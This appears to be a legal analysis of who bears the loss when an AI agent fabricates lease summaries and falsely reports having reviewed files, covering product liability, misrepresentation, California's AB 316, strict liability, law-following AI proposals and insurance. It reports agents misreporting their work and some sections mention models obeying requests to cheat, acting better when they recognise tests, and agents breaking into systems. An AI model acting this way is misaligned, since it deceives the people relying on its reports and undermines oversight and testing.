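In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, announced a review of the Act, including its treatment of pure software. Extending the Act to software would help people injured by software, but it would not help the lease client unless Parliament also added financial losses, which would be a much larger change.

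### Whether an unused fix is a design defect

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For the lease product, the obvious alternative is a feature that compares the list of leases with the log of opened files and blocks the report if they do not match.

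If this feature costs £20,000 to build and firms use the product for 1,000 reviews, it costs £20 a review. The expected loss is £4,000 a review if the agent falsely claims full coverage in 1% of reviews and each false claim costs a client £400,000. The feature would be worth building even if it caught only one false claim in a hundred, since it would save £40 a review.

The case against a developer is weaker if the fix is only an extra instruction to the agent. The status line that worked well for Sethi and colleagues helped an older model whose tools had failed, whereas the lease agent's tools may have worked perfectly. Telling agents never to fabricate helped only modestly in tests by Kaynar and colleagues. A developer could reasonably say it had no proven instruction to add. Under the EU directive, a better product on the market also does not in itself show that an older one is defective.

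A court should therefore find it easier to criticise the maker of the lease product than the developer of the underlying model. The maker knows that a review of 200 leases should involve 200 files, but the developer may receive only text and have no way of knowing how many leases the client owns.

A defective design doesn't remove the bar on pure economic loss, but it could help the firm get past a liability cap like OpenAI's, which does not apply to gross negligence. If internal messages showed that a developer on similar terms had tested the comparison, found that it worked, and left it out because blocked reports annoyed customers, the firm would have a serious argument for recovering more than £12,000. If the developer had simply not thought of the comparison, that would probably be ordinary negligence.

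### Advertising "verified" work

A developer that advertises "verified" lease reviews faces a much greater risk of liability than one that sells a general tool with warnings. "Verified" could mean that a lawyer checked the review, that software compared it with the leases, or only that a second agent read the first agent's report. A court would ask what a reasonable buyer would understand by the word, and few buyers would accept a second reading of the same false report as verification.

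If the claim was false and persuaded the firm to buy the product, the firm could sue under the Misrepresentation Act, and the developer would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the claim. The developer would rely on the contract's instruction to check all output, which may show that the firm was careless but is hard to reconcile with a promise that somebody has already checked it. The cap could still limit the damages if it was reasonable and the developer had been honest.

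If the developer knew that nothing verified the reviews, the firm could sue for deceit. The cap would then probably not protect the developer, and the firm's own failure to check would not reduce its damages. The firm could recover the whole £200,000 it had paid the client, not just £12,000.

The client's position depends on whom the developer meant to persuade. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), the House of Lords held that people who bought shares on the market could not sue over a dishonest prospectus, because it was meant for the original subscribers. An advertisement aimed at law firms would raise the same problem for the client. But if the developer gives firms a badge reading "every lease verified" to print on their reviews, it plainly intends clients to rely on the claim. If it knew the claim was false, the client could sue it for deceit and seek the full £900,000. If it was only careless,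 the badge would still be good evidence that it took responsibility towards clients.

Without such a badge, a claim over the review's contents would probably fail. The UKJT thinks a developer is unlikely to be the maker of statements its system produces for someone else's customers. The business that uses the system is a more natural defendant.

### Warning customers that agents overclaim

Some developers publish figures on how often their models make false claims about the work those models have done. These figures serve as a warning, which can help or hurt the developer in court.

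A developer's warning helps because it gives deployers a reason to check. If a developer writes that its agent sometimes reports reading files it has not opened, and a firm sends out 200 summaries without looking at the log, most of the blame belongs with the firm. A specific warning such as "compare the log with your file list" is more useful because it tells the firm what to do, while "output may be inaccurate" could refer to a misread date.

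A warning also shows that the developer foresaw the harm, so it can no longer say that nobody expected an agent to invent its work. A claimant may ask why the developer sold the agent before fixing the fault. Foreseeability matters most if the agent injures someone, because the developer then usually owes a duty of care and the parties may dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. It matters much less in the lease review, where the client's claim fails mainly because its loss is financial.

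On balance, a developer that knows of the problem is better off disclosing it. A claimant could obtain its test results in litigation anyway, and hiding them while advertising reliability could turn a negligence claim into one for fraud. But the warning mainly benefits the developer. It shifts responsibility to the firm and may help prove that the partner knew of the risk, while the amount the client can recover still depends on the firm's liability cap. Anthropic's terms require business customers to pass the warning on to their own users, which helps a client only if someone does so before the client relies on the work.

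### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. It covers the lease firm as well as both kinds of developer, and it is broader than Utah's provision because it applies beyond consumer protection and does not require the AI to talk to a consumer.

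The statute leaves defendants free to use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that someone else was at fault. Before these exceptions were added, two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill could exclude any evidence about an AI system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB 316*, a later analysis, notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants could still use.

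If the lease dispute came before a Californian court, the statute would affect these arguments:

| Argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided on its own to skip the leases, so we are not liable" | No |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would skip them" | Yes |
| "The firm should have checked the log" | Yes, as evidence of the firm's fault |
| "We owed the client no duty to prevent financial loss" | Yes |

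A developer can thus still present much of its argument about autonomy as evidence about foreseeability. But it must then show that the behaviour was unforeseeable, or at least cast doubt on the plaintiff's evidence that it was foreseeable. That would be difficult because false completion claims are so widely documented.

AB 316 will probably have a modest practical effect. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as one attempt. It also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The bill bars a bad argument before a court can accept it, but the lease client would still need to establish a duty of care that covers its loss.

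### Who bears the loss in variant C

Assume that the cap is valid, that the firm's claim against the developer succeeds up to 12 months' fees, and that nobody has insurance. The £400,000 overpayment then divides as follows:

1. The client loses £400,000 and recovers £200,000 from the firm, so it bears £200,000.
2. The firm pays £200,000 and recovers £12,000 from the developer, so it bears £188,000.
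3. The developer bears £12,000, or 3% of the overpayment.

The client also bears the £500,000 fall in the market, which makes its total loss £700,000. If the firm has professional indemnity insurance, the insurer would probably pay most of the firm's share.

These shares give the developer little financial reason to prevent the next false report. If 100 firms had the same experience, their clients would overpay by £40m and the developer would owe at most £1.2m. A £2m fix that prevented all 100 cases would save far more than it cost, but a developer that considered only its legal liability would not pay for it. Developers have other reasons to act, since customers may leave. The firm has a much stronger incentive to check, though its cap means it also pays for less than half of the harm.

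### When an employee pays

An associate who ran the agent carelessly will rarely have to pay, because the firm is vicariously liable for the mistake and clients prefer to sue a business with money and insurance.

The risk increases if the firm fails. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor carelessly valued a house, and his employer then went bankrupt without insurance to cover the claim. The Court of Appeal held the surveyor personally liable to the buyer because he had signed the valuation, even though they had never met. An associate who signs a lease review in their own name could face a similar claim, and the firm's liability cap would protect them only if the contract extended it to employees.

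In theory, an English employer can also recover its loss from a careless employee, as one did in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). Insurers later agreed not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

An employee who knowingly passes on invented work is personally liable for deceit, even if they acted for the firm. The employer would usually be liable to the client too, but could then seek to recover from the employee whatever the employee could pay.

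### How the result changes in variant A

Because the partner in variant A committed deceit, the £200,000 cap would not normally apply, and the client could also claim for losses from the fall in the market. The firm would probably recover nothing from the developer, because the partner was not misled and chose to send out the review anyway.

| Who bears the loss | Variant C, overpayment only | Variant C, including the market fall | Variant A, including the market fall |
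|---|---|---|---|
| Client | £200,000 | £700,000 | £0 |
| Firm | £188,000 | £188,000 | £900,000 |
| Developer | £12,000 | £12,000 | £0 |
| Total | £400,000 | £900,000 | £900,000 |

The agent behaved identically in both variants, but the partner's knowledge shifts £700,000 of the loss from the client to the firm, and the developer no longer owes even its £12,000.

The client gets this result only if someone can pay. The partner is personally liable alongside the firm, which may help. But if the firm and the partner have £150,000 between them and the insurer refuses to cover fraud, the client still loses £750,000, which is £50,000 more than it would have lost in variant C with an insured firm.

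## Losses that no one intended and care would not have prevented

In variant D, the client can lose £400,000 even though nobody lied, was careless or broke a promise. Suppose the firm promised only reasonable care, and a competent firm would also have stopped after comparing 20 leases. The agent opened all 200 files, so there was no warning in the log, but it invented the terms of five leases. The developer had used the best training and testing methods available.

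Freshfields quotes the UKJT's view that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the client bears the whole loss. Enyo Law lists the exceptions as contractual warranties and strict liability for death, injury or damage to private property, and none of them applies here.

### Leaving the loss with the client

One reason to keep the present rule is that the firm and the client can put a price on the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, there is a 1% chance that the agent has invented terms for five leases. A sample of 20 misses all five about 59% of the time, so the expected loss that remains after the check is

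0.01 × 0.587 × £400,000 ≈ £2,350.

The firm could offer the review for £40,000 with a promise of care, or for about £43,000 with a promise that every summary is accurate. A client that buys dozens of properties a year might choose the cheaper review and absorb an occasional loss. A client buying its only property might pay the extra £3,000. If the law always made the firm bear the loss, both would have to buy the more expensive version.

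This works only if the parties know the risk. At a 5% risk, the same promise is worth about £11,700. A client that has never seen the agent's test results cannot tell which figure is right, and the firm may not know either. A business spending £5.0m has good reason to ask how the agent performed on other jobs of this size, and to be suspicious if the firm refuses to promise accuracy at any price. Someone buying a £60 tax check won't ask about this, which is why consumer law sets many of the terms for her.

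Bargaining between the client and the firm also has little effect on the developer. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) considers a retailer that relies on faulty AI, and asks whether the retailer, the supplier of the application or the developer of the model should bear the loss. Their contracts mostly decide this, so the developer, which is best able to change the model's behaviour, may pay almost nothing.

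The present rule is tolerable for a business client that can ask questions and buy a stronger promise. It is much harder to defend for a small business that has to accept standard terms and falls outside consumer law.

### Treating an agent like an employee

A second approach would make a deployer liable for its agent's acts in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. The difference is clearest when a human associate writes the same five false summaries and the partner checks them in the same way.

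| Who wrote the false summaries | What the firm owes the client |
|---|---|
| An associate who invented the terms | Up to £900,000, for the associate's deceit; the cap would probably not apply |
| An associate who carelessly misread the leases | £200,000, because the cap limits a £400,000 negligence claim |
| An agent that invented the terms | Nothing |

A firm's own care does not protect it from liability for an employee's wrongdoing. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing two cottages over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although it knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it. A firm that gives the clerk's job to an AI agent escapes this liability, so it has a reason to automate the work even if the AI agent is no more reliable than the clerk.

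The usual reasons for vicarious liability also apply to AI agents. In *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), Lord Phillips explained that an employer usually has more money or insurance than the employee, benefits from the work, creates the risk by assigning it, and has some control over how the employee does it. All of this is true of the lease firm and its agent. But vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by a person, and an AI agent is not a person.

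*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, argues that anyone who deploys a model should be criminally and civilly liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did.

A commenter objected that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. But another participant pointed out that American prosecutors would rarely charge a company over one act of misconduct by a junior employee. The commenter's objection is convincing for the lease review. Lord Phillips's reasons justify making a firm compensate its client, but not convicting an honest partner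 of fraud.

Judging the agent's intent would also make the client's case expensive, because the client's experts would have to show whether the agent in some sense knew that it had no basis for the terms. Under a simpler rule, the firm would be liable if a competent person doing the same job would not have handed over this work. No competent reviewer invents a rent, so the firm would be liable, and no one would need to establish what the agent believed.

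On that rule, the firm would owe £200,000, the same as for a careless associate. This seems the best version of the idea because it removes the legal advantage of replacing an associate with an agent, without treating a careful firm as a fraudster or making it liable for the fall in the market. It is also close to the approach of Ayres and Balkin, who would stop people from lowering their duty of care by using an AI.

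Deployers could reasonably complain that they have less control over an agent than over an employee. A firm can dismiss an associate who invents lease terms, and fear of prosecution deters most people from inventing them. The firm cannot retrain the developer's model, and it may recover only £12,000 from the developer. But the firm chose the agent and set its task. If compensating clients makes the agent more expensive than an associate, the agent was cheaper only because clients paid for its mistakes.

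The duties that a hospital cannot delegate are an existing model for such a rule. Mills & Reeve notes that the UKJT discussed them in its final statement but not in its consultation draft. Parliament would probably have to legislate to extend the same principle to a commercial lease review.

### Strict liability for deployers or developers

Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay even for an error that a competent person might have made. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Supporters of strict liability think it is inadequate, and would put the loss on whoever can most cheaply prevent or insure against it.

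Making the lease firm pay for every loss would not necessarily make it check more leases. At a 1% risk, checking more than 20 costs more than it saves, so the firm would still stop there. But the firm would gain more from using a better agent. If a more honest agent halved the risk to 0.5%, the firm would save about £1,170 a review, or £117,000 over 100 reviews. Under the present law, clients get that saving, so a firm that already meets the standard of care has little financial reason to pay more for the better agent.

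Strict liability could also encourage testing. A participant in the forum discussion observed that a negligence rule may lead companies to avoid gathering evidence of risk, since a claimant could use it to show that they knew about the problem. Under strict liability, a company has to pay whether or not it knew, so not knowing no longer protects it. This is a strong argument in a field where nobody has settled what adequate testing looks like.

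It is less clear whether the deployer or the developer should pay. The developer can fix a training fault for thousands of firms, but the deployer, here the lease firm, knows what the job requires, how many leases there are and what the client will do with the review. A workable rule might make the firm pay first, then let it recover the money from the developer if the fault lay in the model, regardless of the developer's liability cap.

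Britain uses a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove fault or work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner caused the crash. But the Act covers death, injury and property damage, not purely financial loss.

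Strict liability is harder to extend to financial loss. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo worried about liability to an indeterminate class, and that worry would be even greater if claimants did not have to prove carelessness. The same fault could also recur in many jobs. If an update led the agent to invent terms in 10,000 reviews, and each client lost £400,000, the developer would owe £4bn. The clients would all be identifiable, but few companies could pay that much.

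A legislature could limit these claims by letting only the client that paid for the work sue, only over the transaction the work was for, and only up to a fixed amount. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance. Operators would have paid up to €2m for death or injury, and up to €1m for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The proposal never became law and might not have classed a lease-review agent as high-risk, but it shows that strict liability for financial loss can be limited.

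With limits of this kind, strict liability is a reasonable option for the firm, which would owe it only to its own paying client, but it is much harder to justify making the developer liable to every client of every firm. The developer cannot see what each job is worth, so it can't charge more for a review that supports a £5m purchase than for one that supports a £50,000 purchase.

### Agents that obey the law

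A fourth approach regulates the agent's design. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey those duties. Such an agent would be loyal to its user but refuse illegal orders. Without this constraint, an agent might become an "AI henchman", in the paper's term.

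Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts and search for new cases, and could eventually consult a lawyer about a difficult question. They focus mainly on future agents as capable as human experts, especially in government, where legal immunity often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits.

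The law of fraud is an awkward fit for this approach, since it depends on what the speaker knew. But a regulator could enforce a version of it without making any finding about the agent's intent:

1. The law forbids an agent to state a fact about a document unless it can identify the passage that supports it, or to claim it did work that its record does not show.
2. The developer trains the agent to follow this rule and to refuse instructions to break it.
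3. Before the agent goes on sale, a tester gives it long jobs with missing files, broken tools and users who ask for false results, then compares its reports with the records.
4. If too many reports break the rule, the developer may not sell the agent for that kind of work.

This rule is stricter than the law of fraud, because an honest mistake would also count against the agent. The rule resembles section 526 of the Restatement, except that the tester would check only whether a statement had a basis, not whether the speaker knew it lacked one.

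A law-following agent would be most useful against a dishonest user. If a partner typed "fill in any gaps with typical terms", the agent would refuse, unlike the models in the *Nature* experiments, which obeyed most requests to cheat. In variant D, however, nobody asked for false terms. Kaynar and colleagues found that an instruction never to fabricate helped only a little, and a general instruction to obey the law might do no better. Requiring the agent to quote its source should work better, because ordinary software can check whether the quotation appears in the lease. Testing is also imperfect, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

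The proposal does not compensate the client either, because an agent has no money. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* suggests a connection with vicarious liability, since an agent with real legal duties could commit a wrong for which its deployer was liable. The article prefers this to pretending that a human had acted, which might lead courts to overlook important differences between people and AI systems. But Parliament could make deployers liable with a single sentence of legislation, without giving agents any duties. The stronger reason for the proposal is that it might prevent falsified work, and O'Keefe and colleagues themselves present it as a complement to liability.

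### Proposals in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents.

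The directive would have done little for the client in variant D, who would still have had to prove fault. It would have been more useful to someone who suspected carelessness but could not get the records to prove it, provided the AI was high-risk.

In England and Wales, the Law Commission's review of product liability was still under way when Freshfields wrote in July 2026. A reform would help the lease client only if it extended the Consumer Protection Act to cover software, financial loss and losses suffered by businesses.

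In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would create a federal safety regime for the most advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs's office quotes her concern about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Targeted News Service dates the draft's release to 2 December 2026.

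No one intended the invented lease terms, but that alone does not bring the client's loss within the draft. Neither Jacobs's announcement nor the summary by Hashim and colleagues mentions purely financial loss. A false report is also less obviously an action "against" a third party than a break-in, and the firm, as the developer's customer, may not be a third party. The client therefore cannot count on the draft to cover its loss. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

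Another proposal, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers for harm that expressly includes "financial harm". Courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited liability. An American lease client would have a much better chance of recovering its loss under this bill, but strict product liability normally still requires proof of a defect, and one set of invented terms might not prove that the whole agent was defective.

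The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would direct more claims towards developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, lets "any person" bring a claim, which in federal law normally includes companies. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm.

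The RISE Act of 2025 takes the opposite approach. Its text on Congress.wiki would give developers immunity from some claims over errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. Claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would survive. The immunity rests on the assumption that the professional is the right person to catch the error, which is reasonable in variant C. In variant D, the professional checked carefully and still missed the error, so the client would have nobody to sue.

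Some campaigners want strict liability only for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, justifies this with a finding that AI could cause harm too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure. A £400,000 loss on a property is not that large. According to the institute's one-page summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer (Future of Life Institute (2026)), which could be useful for ordinary losses too.

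None of these American proposals is law. California's AB 316 is law, but it only removes a defence and does not give the client in variant D a new claim.

### What insurance pays for

Professional indemnity insurance does not fill this gap, because it covers a client's loss only if the firm is legally liable for it. In variant D the firm owes nothing, so its insurer would pay for lawyers to defend the claim but would pay the client nothing. In variant C the insurer would normally pay the £200,000, less the firm's excess.

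Insurance also makes it harder for the firm to sell the £43,000 review. Professional indemnity policies commonly exclude liability that a firm has only because it gave a guarantee. If the firm promises that every summary is accurate and a careful check misses five fabrications, the firm may have to pay the client from its own funds. It should therefore ask its insurer to approve the promise before making it.

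The Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum insurance terms for law firms in England and Wales let an insurer refuse to cover anyone who committed or condoned dishonesty, but require it to keep covering their innocent colleagues. A company counts as dishonest only if all its directors were involved. A law firm with one dishonest partner, as in variant A, could still have cover, and the insurer could try to recover its payout from that partner.

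An AI agent is not an insured person, so its fabrications should not trigger this exclusion. That could change if a new law treated the agent's intent as the firm's own. An insurer might then argue that the firm itself had been dishonest. If that argument succeeded, the client would win a larger judgment against a firm with no insurance to pay it. Any such law should state that it attributes the agent's conduct to the firm only to determine compensation.

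Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. These would matter little to the lease client, because such policies mainly cover physical injury and property damage. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, meant for professional liability policies among others, which excludes claims arising from any use of AI. A firm with that exclusion in its policy would have to pay the £200,000 in variant C itself. Insurers of English solicitors have less freedom to add exclusions, because solicitors' compulsory cover may contain only those that the regulator's terms allow.

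Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures developers' guarantees about how well their systems perform, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters for losses when AI performs worse than expected. Such cover suits variant D better because it can pay without proof of carelessness. If the developer guaranteed that no more than 1% of lease summaries would contain invented terms, five in 200 (2.5%) would break the guarantee. But if the policy pays only when the agent performs worse than it did in the past, an agent that has always invented terms at the same rate would not trigger it.

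The client would also need a right to the money, since these policies normally pay the business that bought them. The simplest solution is for the firm to give the client a guarantee and insure it. At a 1% risk, the insurer would have to charge more than £2,350 a review to cover its costs and the chance that the 1% estimate is wrong. It would also want to limit how many firms using the same model it covered, because one faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once.
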